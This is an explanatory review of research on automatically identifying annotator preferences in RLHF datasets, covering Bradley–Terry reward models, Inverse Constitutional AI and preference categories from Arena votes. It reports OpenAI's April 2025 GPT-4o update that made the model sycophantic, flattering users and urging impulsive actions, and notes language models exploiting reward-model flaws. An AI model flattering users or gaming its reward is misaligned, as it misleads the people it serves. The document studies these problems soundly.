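# Automatically identifying preferences in human feedback data, and their use for personalisation and safety

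## What a preference dataset records and how it shapes a model

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train them to predict text and then adjust them using feedback on what they write. Much of that feedback consists of comparisons, in which an annotator (a person or, in some datasets, an AI model) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The record of each choice is a pairwise label, and a collection of comparisons is a preference dataset. Developers use these datasets to train and rank models, so the annotators' tastes influence how the product behaves. Hardly anyone writes those tastes down, but since 2024 several research groups have tried to identify them automatically and describe them in words that a person can check.

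*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) illustrates a comparison with the prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" Response A is a plain yes, on the ground that meat in a split roll is a sandwich. Response B opens with hot-dog and thinking-face emojis and leaves the answer to individual belief. If the annotator picks A, the dataset records the prompt $p$, the two responses $r_A$ and $r_B$, and a label $y = 1$. The label would be 0 if B had won.

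The annotator may have wanted a straight answer, disliked emojis, or held a strong opinion about hot dogs. Each of these reasons concerns a feature, a describable way in which the two responses differ, but the dataset records the same $y = 1$ for all of them.

The strength of a preference can also be lost, sometimes by design. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let annotators mark how strongly they preferred a response. They then discarded the comparisons at the weakest setting and weighted the rest equally, so mild and emphatic preferences became the same label. Votes without a winner pose another problem. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a study of votes from the public comparison site Arena, counts a tie as half a win for each model and excludes votes for "both bad", so rejecting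 both responses has no effect on its rankings.

Collecting ratings can avoid some of this loss. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people rate each response on a slider, partly because ratings can be converted to rankings but not the reverse. For example, scores of 90 and 85 yield the same pairwise label as scores of 90 and 10. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating is harder than choosing, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

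### From votes to a trained model

To learn from many thousands of votes, developers need a rule that connects votes to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a score $s$ and sets the probability that A beats B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the plain yes scores 1.5 and the emoji reply scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that the plain yes wins 73% of votes. A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 3 means the higher-scoring reply wins 95%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

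Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, use the formula to rank whole language models, with one score per model. Leaderboards often stretch the scale so that a gap of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A reward model applies the same formula to single responses. It is a language model that developers have altered to output one number for a prompt and a response together, and they train it on pairwise labels. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write out the standard training objective, which is to minimise, over all pairs, the sum of

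$$-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$$

In the hot-dog example, this penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose the plain yes, as the scores predicted, and 1.31 if she chose the emoji reply. Training then raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's, and changes the scores more when the vote went against their prediction.

Most datasets contain only one annotator's vote on each pair, so the reward model can't learn the 73% from repeated votes. It can predict votes on new pairs well only by learning patterns that hold across many old ones. If responses with emojis tend to lose, emojis lower the score, whether or not anyone voted against those responses because of the emojis. In this way, a preference that nobody stated, and perhaps nobody holds in that form, gets into the training signal.

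The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Bai and colleagues tested how far the scores can be trusted. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then optimised a language model against one and scored its responses with both. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the two sets of scores roughly matched. Beyond that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit flaws specific to that reward model.

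Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores each response by how much more probable the model in training makes it than a frozen reference copy does. It then puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model so that the chosen responses score higher than the rejected ones. The votes enter the formula just as they do in RLHF, but DPO leaves no separate scorer to inspect.

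### The datasets

The meaning of a vote depends on who cast it, which prompt it was for, and where the two responses came from. The few datasets that recur in this research differ in all three.

Arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena under LMSYS, a collaboration of several universities, and later became LMArena. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024; *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million votes. Users write all the prompts, and the site picks the models, favouring pairs of similar strength. Nobody recruits or instructs the voters. The site has published several datasets that are not interchangeable. Movva and colleagues used Arena Human Preference 100K and 140K. The data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* do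 not identify the voter, whereas *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) used Chatbot Arena Conversations to study individual users.

HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless") is a dataset from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. Paid crowdworkers from MTurk (US-based workers only) and Upwork held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. At one stage, about twenty people accounted for some 80% of the data. In the helpfulness part, workers asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response, so anyone training a harmless model has to reverse those votes. Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of pairs,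 Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset of slider ratings, comes from 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, some on a subject of their choice, some about their values and some about topics that divide their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening prompt and were told to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. In later turns, participants saw two responses from the model they had rated highest. Every rating links to a pseudonymous profile with the participant's demographics and stated values. To turn the ratings into pairwise labels, Movva and colleagues paired only the best-rated response with the worst-rated one.

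*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a preference dataset built at Meta because the team had found that the usual way of producing candidate responses covers too narrow a range of values. They asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to reflect different values, and the choices varied widely within every country. They also sampled answers to the same prompts from 21 language models. In English, nearly all of these leaned towards secular values and self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses included one with traditional values. Someone who prefers a religious condolence to a secular one cannot record that preference if no model writes a religious one. When the team instead instructed a single model to generate four responses "that represent diverse values",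 the share rose to 60%.

Community Alignment uses that instruction to generate three of the four candidate responses in the first turn of a conversation. The fourth is the default response of Meta's Llama model. The 3,603 annotators, hired in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, made 233,319 comparisons, some on fixed prompts and some on prompts they wrote themselves. The dataset is unusually useful for finding the reasons behind their choices, because they explained 44% of those choices in writing and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. The larger number of conversations also gives researchers more data for fitting a model to one annotator.

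AlpacaEval is smaller and tidier. Findeis and colleagues use 648 of its comparisons, each labelled by four human annotators. The instructions come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which combined 805 of them from five existing test sets to resemble the requests people sent to a public demo. Its evaluation compares the tested model's response with one from a fixed reference model, OpenAI's Davinci003. Dubois and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with one another on 66% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. So when a method fails to reproduce a human vote, a second human would often have disagreed with that vote too.

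Movva and colleagues also used three other datasets. Stanford Human Preferences pairs comments that people wrote under the same Reddit post and infers the label from upvotes. No reader had to choose between the two comments, so Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. People also upvote for different reasons. The instructions for an AI judge in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) mention helpfulness, relevance and how entertaining an answer is. PKU-SafeRLHF collects comparisons of answers that Llama-family models gave to safety-related prompts. Movva and colleagues used the version that merges several judgements into one label. The Tulu 3 mixture, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines responses from the model in training with responses from other models, and AI judges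 supply the labels.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Commercial developers also collect votes from their own users, and training on these votes can make a model sycophantic if the developer doesn't know what behaviour they reward. This happened with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

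OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. A thumbs-up rates one response rather than comparing two, but like a pairwise label, it doesn't record the user's reason, such as whether they received good advice or enjoyed the praise.

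It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the thumbs data. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removes the changes one at a time. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from earlier the same week, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, which fits the longer account but adds no measurements.

How the update passed review is better documented, and more worrying. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch because users had responded well. User approval was part of the training signal and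 a large part of the test, and a test that relies on approval will not expose a fault that users reward.

### Testing attributes chosen in advance

Researchers had been looking for hidden preferences well before this episode, one hypothesis at a time. They would choose an attribute, measure it in both responses of every pair, and check whether it predicted the vote. Length was an early and frequent subject of these tests because a program can count words. Other teams tested for sycophancy and overconfidence. Findeis and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatically correct text over truthful text.

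In 2024, Go and colleagues extended the idea from one attribute to several with compositional preference models. A language model scores each response on 13 preset features, and a simple statistical model learns how much weight to give each score. A person can read the parts of the resulting reward model.

The approach is still used, and it works up to a point, because a few well-chosen attributes can carry a good deal of information about votes. Using HH-RLHF, Oprea and Bâra gave ten reward models four measurements in addition to the text: the response's length, whether it refuses, how toxic it is, and how closely it matches the prompt. These raised the best AUC from below 0.74 to 0.84, where AUC is a score for ranking predictions on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

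But a list drawn up in advance cannot reveal an attribute that nobody thought to include. Movva and colleagues later found that annotators in Community Alignment tended to vote against responses that stress environmental sustainability, apparently because the subject had little to do with the prompts. A researcher would be unlikely to start from that hypothesis. A fixed list can also lead researchers to identify the wrong attribute. Longer responses tend to contain more headings and bullet points, so researchers who measure only length will mistake annotators' preferences about formatting for preferences about length.

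Reward models, by contrast, can respond to anything in the text, whether or not it is on a list, but they output a single number with no reason attached. People could find reasons by reading the pairs, but 233,319 comparisons are too many for any team to read by hand. The automatic methods that appeared from 2024 onwards derive the list of attributes from the data. Some have a language model propose reasons for individual votes. Others train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two responses down into a few recurring features.

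## Inverse Constitutional AI: principles that reproduce annotators' choices

In constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution. A language model uses the constitution to criticise and revise its own responses. The model also uses it to pick the better response in each of many pairs, and these choices replace human votes as training labels.

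Findeis and colleagues run the process backwards. Their method, Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), starts from a preference dataset and looks for a constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices as the annotators. Each principle is a one-sentence rule for choosing between two responses, such as "select the more concise response". The aim is to find

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n$$

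where $c$ is a constitution, $p_o$ is the set of original labels, and $p_M(c)$ is the set of labels that a language model $M$ produces when its prompt contains $c$. Agreement is the share of original labels that the model reproduces, also known as reconstruction accuracy. If annotators voted on 100 pairs and the model matches 66 of their votes, the constitution scores 66%, whereas tossing a coin would score about 50%.

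The constitution may contain at most $n$ principles, usually five. Without this limit, it could have a separate rule for every pair and reproduce the whole dataset without explaining any of it. Tim Kostolansky posed a problem of the same name in a 2024 MIT thesis, but he did not test his principles by reconstructing the labels.

### The five steps

Nobody can try every possible constitution, so the algorithm has a language model guess principles and then keeps the ones that predict votes.

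In the first step, generation, the model receives one pair and its label and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. For the hot-dog pair in the previous section, it might suggest "select the response that answers directly" or "select the response without emojis". Each pair normally goes through two prompts, because Findeis and colleagues found it hard to get a varied set of rules from one. One prompt asks for any likely rule. The other tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses and asks for rules that select a bad trait, which explains why some ICAI principles sound perverse.

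Many of the candidate principles repeat one another. In the clustering step, the algorithm converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar principles. In the subsampling step, it picks one principle at random from each group.

Next, a language model tests every remaining principle on every pair in the training data, judging whether the principle favours one response, favours the other, or isn't relevant. The algorithm then counts how often each principle agrees and disagrees with the original labels.

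Finally, the filtering step removes principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, along with those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$. This ranking favours principles that apply to many pairs. Out of 100 pairs, a principle that applies to 90 and is right on 54 scores 18, while one that applies to 15 and is right on 13 scores 11.

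Testing and filtering contribute the most to accuracy. When Findeis and colleagues replaced these two steps with a random choice of principles, accuracy fell in all four settings, from 87% to 52% in one and from 66% to 41% in another.

Generation is the weak point, because later steps can discard a bad principle but can't improve it. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) re-ran the algorithm and found that many principles fitted only the pair they came from. One was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). Because the subsampling step draws at random, it can choose a principle like this over a more general one in the same group.

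Henneking and Beger asked the model for more general principles and replaced the random draw with the most central principle in each group. In a more elaborate version, they first grouped pairs whose responses differed similarly in content, style or sentiment, and showed the model three pairs at a time. They tested both versions on 500 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses, using only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.8% with the simpler changes and to 76.2% with the more elaborate version.

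But on 500 harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, the elaborate version raised accuracy only from 60.65% to 60.75%. A constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on the same pairs. The extracted principles therefore raised the judge's accuracy only about four points above what it achieved without useful guidance.

Pairwise labels don't record how strongly one response was preferred. Another experiment added this information by including the UltraFeedback ratings in the generation prompt of the simpler version, and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.8%. The model guessed reasons better when the prompt showed how much better the chosen response was.

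With three pairs instead of one, the model still guesses from a tiny part of the data. Movva and colleagues later compared ICAI with sparse autoencoder features, which a network learns from the whole dataset.

### Known rules and reversed votes

To check whether ICAI could recover rules at all, Findeis and colleagues made three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The first used rules on which a language model should have no firm opinion: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The second used rules that favour truthful, helpful and polite answers. The third was the second with its labels reversed.

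Inverse Constitutional AI compares GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices between responses when it is given a constitution with its choices when it is not. On the neutral set, the constitution raised accuracy from 38% to 87%, and on the reversed set from 0% to 84%. Where the model already agreed with every label without a constitution, adding one lowered accuracy from 100% to 92%. All these scores come from the same pairs that produced the constitutions, so they don't show how well the constitutions work on new data.

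The paper probably describes its colour rule for the neutral set backwards. The stated rule was to prefer green, but the best constitution for that set favours blue and reproduced 29 of the 30 labels. That would hardly be possible if the ten labels about colour favoured green. The method is useful for catching such mismatches between what people think a dataset rewards and what it does reward.

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on human votes from AlpacaEval, using the majority choice of its four annotators. In each of six runs, they generated a constitution from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o matched 73% of the majority votes as the default judge and 68% when given the constitution. They suggest that the judge relied on the few principles in its prompt and lost some of its more nuanced model of human preferences.

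The default judge already agreed with the annotators so often that this test could show little about the constitution, so the paper also reports results with all the labels reversed. The default judge then scored 27%, and the constitution raised this to 66%. In a larger version, with 324 pairs for generating the constitution and 324 for testing, it raised the score from 34% to 61%.

These gains are less impressive given that a judge that simply reverses its default answer scores 72% on the smaller reversed set. The single idea "choose the worse response" therefore explains the labels better than the five discovered principles did. The experiment does show that GPT-4o can infer principles from a few dozen votes and follow them even when they contradict its default judgments. For example, one principle in the best constitution selects the response that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic".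 But the experiment is a poor test of whether ICAI can detect subtle preferences, because reversing every label creates one large, obvious pattern.

The result also depends on which model uses the constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39% on the smaller reversed set with constitutions GPT-4o had written. When Findeis and colleagues gave one of the best constitutions to different models, GPT-4o scored 70%, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku each scored between 58% and 60%.

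ICAI's advantage is that it needs little data. A reward model with 400 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same small training set, scored 38% on the reversed test. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on far more data might outperform the constitution, though nobody could read the reasons for its choices.

### Constitutions for single users and groups

Because ICAI can work with so few votes, it can produce a constitution for one person. Findeis and colleagues generated three principles for each of two users in Chatbot Arena Conversations, a release of 33,000 votes. The users had different tastes. One had cast 12 votes and the other nine, so the researchers had to test the principles on the same votes they had used to generate them.

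Each user's own constitution reproduced their votes best. For the user with 12 votes, it reproduced 93% on average, compared with 83% for both the default judge and the other user's constitution. For the user with nine votes, it reproduced 94%, compared with 89% for the default judge and 80% for the other user's constitution. The default judge already reproduced ten of the 12 votes and eight of the nine, so a personal constitution gained on average about one vote for the first user and half a vote for the second.

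The principles are very specific. One is to prefer the response that gets the timeline of The Beatles right, and another is to prefer the one that keeps a "consistent dark and ominous tone". This is partly because the researchers changed the generation prompt to ask for specific rules. But a rule about The Beatles describes one past request, and the experiment doesn't show whether either constitution would predict the person's next vote.

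Findeis and colleagues also tried to explain differences between groups in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues had reported that participants born in one region ranked Mistral-7b unusually high, and that those born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low, but they had no definite explanation. Findeis and colleagues took 30 pairs in which the first group chose Mistral-7b over another model, and 80 in which the second group rejected Llama-2-7b. Again, they had too few pairs to hold any back for testing.

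On the 30 Mistral pairs, the group's own constitution scored 77%, the default judge 58% and the other group's constitution 50%. The principles in the Mistral constitution mostly favoured concise responses without repetition. On the 80 Llama pairs, the gain over the default judge was smaller, from 57% to 61%. The constitutions for that group varied more and often favoured extra detail or practical steps.

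The way the pairs were selected makes it unsafe to conclude that people in one region like short answers and people in the other like long ones. Mistral's response won all 30 pairs in its set. If Mistral tends to write shorter responses than its rivals, ICAI will produce a principle favouring conciseness whoever cast the votes. A fairer test would also run ICAI on pairs where people from other regions chose Mistral, and compare the resulting constitutions.

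Findeis and colleagues have a related worry that when several explanations fit a group's votes, someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice. Their software displays a warning about interpretation whenever it generates a constitution.

### Biases towards length and lists

ICAI has more data to work with when it is used to study a whole dataset. To look for biases, Findeis and colleagues generated and tested 400 candidate principles on 1,000 pairs, half from PRISM and half from a later Arena release, published on the data science site Kaggle. They picked out the suspicious principles by hand and had GPT-4o-mini test them on 13,253 pairs from three datasets. The table paraphrases five of these principles. Each cell gives the principle's accuracy on the pairs where it applied, followed by the share of pairs where it applied, both rounded.

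| Principle | AlpacaEval (648 pairs) | Arena (5,115 pairs) | PRISM (7,490 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the "overly lengthy" response | 52% / 80% | 57% / 97% | 58% / 97% |
| Prefer a numbered list | 73% / 12% | 62% / 46% | 72% / 18% |
| Prefer redundant information | 45% / 7% | 40% / 13% | 35% / 3% |
| Prefer a definitive, unnuanced stance | 59% / 11% | 57% / 11% | 49% / 31% |
| Prefer neutrality to information | 50% / 2% | 41% / 10% | 58% / 46% |

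The preference for length is weak but affects almost every pair in Arena and PRISM, whereas the stronger preference for numbered lists affects fewer. ICAI still ranks the length principle higher in PRISM, with about 15 more correct than incorrect votes per 100 pairs, compared with about eight for lists. The preference for length appears in PRISM even though Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their responses short.

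The word "overly" may be misleading, because it is the sort of wording that the prompt for bad traits produces. The votes show only that the longer response won more often than it lost. Annotators usually voted against responses that GPT-4o-mini judged to contain redundant information, so they seem to have liked length, or something that comes with it, rather than padding. ICAI can't separate the effect of length from the effects of what comes with it because it tests each principle on its own. The advantage it finds for lists may therefore include some of the advantage of length.

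Other preferences depended on the dataset. PRISM participants tended to choose neutral responses over informative ones, and Arena voters did the opposite. This may be because many PRISM conversations concern values and divisive topics, on which people may not want a chatbot to take sides. Annotators in AlpacaEval and Arena preferred responses that took a definitive stance, but Findeis and colleagues note that they may have been reacting against models that hedge too much.

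None of the constitutions showed a bias about gender or minority groups, but Findeis and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the data are free of such bias. They expect social biases to affect small subsets of pairs, where the annotators' choices also have more innocent explanations. The usual rule against principles relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs would also remove many principles that describe such biases.

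### When annotators write down their reasons

ICAI's guesses about single votes are easier to judge when the annotator has written down a reason. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explain their choices. The prompt is the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The preferred response points out the two unfamiliar words and asks for more context.

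The annotator found the losing response a little snarky and the request for English dismissive. A reader who saw only the label might guess that the annotator wanted more detail. A principle about detail would reproduce this vote perfectly but misstate the reason for it.

Bell and colleagues therefore changed the generation step so that the language model turns written reasons into principles instead of guessing from the label. They took five principles from HelpSteer2 this way. Another five came from the PRISM survey, where participants described how an AI should behave before they talked to any models. They then compared this ten-principle constitution with one ICAI had produced from the HelpSteer2 votes.

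Of 51 people who saw both constitutions, 41 personally preferred the one based on reasons and stated values. The written reasons may not explain this preference, because half of the winning constitution came from the survey. When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either source. The survey's principles may have made the difference for the people who compared whole constitutions, since all 70 of their comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the constitution that included those principles.

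Votes on everyday requests rarely bring up such concerns. If a model almost never writes something vile, annotators have little chance to vote against it, and ICAI can't recover their objection. This omission matters if a developer trains a model with the constitution. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of Mistral-7B, one on each constitution, and gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Harmful or violent suggestions appeared in 37% of responses from the ICAI-trained model and 11% from the other. The two models did about equally well on a general knowledge test. The researchers coded the responses themselves and trained only one model per constitution, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

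### From a list of principles to a decision

Even a constitution that contains the right reasons can leave a decision open, because principles conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose authors include two of ICAI's original researchers, separates the process into three roles. The discoverer, a language model, proposes principles from the data. The annotator, here also a language model and not the person who cast the original vote, applies each principle to each pair and votes for A, B or "not applicable". The executor turns those votes, or the text of the constitution, into one final decision.

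Suppose that a constitution for the hot-dog pair has these three principles, with invented accuracies from earlier pairs:

| Principle | Accuracy on earlier pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Select the response that answers the question directly | 70% | A, the plain yes |
| Select the response with the friendlier tone | 58% | B, the emoji reply |
| Select the response that allows for other opinions | 56% | B, the emoji reply |

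B wins a majority vote by two to one, but A wins a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies. The constitution and the votes are the same in both cases, and the principles don't specify which method to use.

Neither method is always better. If the principles made their mistakes independently, the best executor would multiply the odds that each principle is right and choose the side with the larger product. The principle favouring A has 70% accuracy, which gives odds of 2.33 to 1. The two favouring B have odds of 1.38 and 1.27, which multiply to 1.76, so A should win. If those two had accuracies of 62% and 60%, their product would be 2.45 and B should win. Real principles overlap, which complicates the calculation.

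In ICAI, the executor is usually a language model with the whole constitution in its prompt. The model may count principles, prioritise one, or fall back on its own preferences, and there is no record of which it did. Clifford and colleagues compared this LLM judge with executors whose workings a person can inspect. They tested all 18 combinations of three datasets (AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena) and six language models, using constitutions of 30 principles.

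The LLM judge and majority vote agreed on 73.4% of new pairs. The judge reproduced 64.5% of the human labels and majority vote 60.7%, although Clifford and colleagues had selected the principles to suit majority vote. They infer that the judge also used criteria beyond the principles, which is plausible, particularly since GPT-4o had done better without a constitution in the original AlpacaEval test. But their comparison does not include a judge without a constitution, so it can't show how much of the 64.5% came from the principles.

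They also trained decision trees, which check one principle at a time and branch on the answer. A single tree reproduced only 58.0% of labels, and Clifford and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why. A branch can't safely stop at A until more than half of the principles have voted for A, because the remaining votes could still change the result. A tree that reproduces majority vote among $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd, therefore needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints. For 29 principles, that is 16,384, while a tree that reproduces priority vote needs only 59. A tree small enough to read will tend to follow a few leading principles and miss the many weak signals that a majority vote adds up.

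### When models read the same principle differently

Majority vote can be inspected, but the votes still come from a language model. When two models both considered an ICAI principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the refined principles described below. A single model agreed with itself on 80.5% of votes across repeated runs, even with its randomness setting at zero. A good part of the disagreement is therefore ordinary inconsistency, and the rest comes from differences in how models interpret the wording.

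Agreement also varied widely between pairs of models. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% of votes on the ICAI principles, nearly as often as a model agrees with itself, while GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67%. Stronger models may reduce the problem, though these results don't show that they would remove it.

The earlier experiments may contain an example. GPT-4o's best constitution for the AlpacaEval votes in their original direction begins with a principle favouring redundant information. But when almost the same wording was tested with GPT-4o-mini on all 648 pairs, the principle applied to few pairs and was wrong more often than right. The two tests did not use exactly the same pairs, so chance may have played a part. It is also possible that GPT-4o classified any longer response as redundant and GPT-4o-mini did not.

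### Refining the principles with ICAI+

ICAI+, Clifford and colleagues' revised version, changes how the discoverer finds principles. It tests each candidate on up to 100 training pairs and soon drops those that rarely apply or are rarely correct. In most runs, it discarded principles below 55% accuracy, accepted those above 65%, and sent the rest back to the discoverer with examples of where they had succeeded and failed. The discoverer then rewrote them, often by adding an exception.

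The rewritten principles apply much more widely. Averaged over the 18 combinations, a principle in an ICAI constitution applied to about 14% of training pairs, and one in an ICAI+ constitution to about 51%. For example, an ICAI constitution for AlpacaEval included a rule about "more specific hashtags", while its ICAI+ counterpart calls for concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

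| Executor | Labels reproduced with ICAI | Labels reproduced with ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Many trees combined (LightGBM) | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The LLM judge improved by one percentage point, which is within the margin of error of about two points on each score. The benefit is clearer for the executors that people can inspect. Majority vote gained almost four points, nearly matching the judge's accuracy, and the two now make the same decision on 78.4% of pairs. Using majority vote instead of the judge therefore loses little accuracy and lets people see why the system chose a response by looking at the vote count.

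Broader principles can also be less informative. One ICAI+ principle is to prefer the response with "the most correct and complete essential information". Few people would dispute this, but it leaves the model to decide what is correct and essential. The models agreed on whether a principle applied to a pair 80.9% of the time for the refined principles, compared with 82.8% for the ICAI principles. Clifford and colleagues attribute most of this drop to GPT-5.4-nano, which may have struggled with the longer wording.

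### Correlation and competing constitutions

Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles correlate with annotators' choices but may not have caused them. AlpacaEval's annotators probably didn't set out to reward redundancy, even if a principle favouring it helps reproduce their votes. The paper's ethics statement says that one can't claim a constitution recovers a person's actual reasoning.

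There is usually no single best constitution. Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on PRISM with two different models. DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about understanding the user's concern, personal relationships and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting the user to say more, managing cash flow and regular maintenance. The DeepSeek constitution reproduced 65.7% of votes on new pairs and the GPT-4o-mini constitution 66.0%, so we can't use accuracy to choose between these accounts of what PRISM participants wanted. Other attempts to explain choices from votes alone face the same problem.

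For someone checking a dataset for safety, a harmful principle that fits the votes is worth acting on even if no annotator used it, because a reward model trained on those votes could learn it. Finding no harmful principle is much weaker evidence about the dataset's safety, because ICAI tests only the principles a language model proposed.

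## Twenty-one preference categories drawn from Arena votes

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to compile a more general inventory of preferences than ICAI, which is designed to find a few principles that reproduce votes. They had GPT-4o explain 18,319 Arena votes one by one, then merged its explanations into 21 categories such as clarity, thoroughness and humour. Their abstract claims that these categories capture more than 89% of "preference variation across individuals", but the experiments support a much narrower claim. If the abstract is right, a developer could describe most of what distinguishes one user's tastes from another's with 21 numbers.

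### From votes to categories

The votes come from Chatbot Arena Conversations, the dataset in which Findeis and colleagues found their two individual users. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), more than 13,000 people compared 20 models in these conversations between April and June 2023. Vodrahalli and colleagues kept only English conversations with a single exchange and a clear winner.

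For each of these, GPT-4o saw the prompt, both responses and the user's choice, and listed likely reasons for the choice. Each reason had a short general name, such as "conciseness", and at least one detailed description, such as "Single-line lambda function" (a compact way of writing code). Because a name like "conciseness" doesn't show whether the user wanted more or less of it, the researchers told GPT-4o to name qualities the user wanted more of. The model also recorded the topic of each conversation.

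This produced 4,469 distinct general names, many of them near-duplicates. GPT-4o sorted the names in batches of fewer than 250, giving similar ones a common label, until 230 categories remained. Finally, the researchers dropped every category that appeared in less than 1% of the comparisons, or about 183 of them, and 21 were left. These are the seven largest:

| Category | Share of comparisons | Topics where it is most common |
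|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% | Computer science and AI; engineering and technology |
| Thoroughness | 39% | Politics; agriculture and food |
| Accuracy | 29% | Sports; history |
| Conciseness | 15% | General knowledge; sports |
| Relevance | 15% | General knowledge; arts and humanities |
| Engagement | 11% | Writing and literature; creativity and innovation |
| Innovation | 5% | Writing and literature; creativity and innovation |

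The shares add up to more than 100% because most comparisons have two categories. The other 14 categories each account for about 4% or less. They include practicality, organisation, following instructions, humour and helpfulness, along with a few that have misleading names. "Environment" is about tone rather than ecology, and "concentration" means staying focused on the subject.

Preferences varied with the topic. In conversations about computer science and AI, GPT-4o often gave a general quality (accuracy, clarity, thoroughness or conciseness) as the reason for a vote, and almost never humour or engagement. In the arts and humanities, humour, innovation and engagement were more common than usual, and the four general qualities were less common. A single category can also cover different things. For example, conciseness in a programming question often means shorter code.

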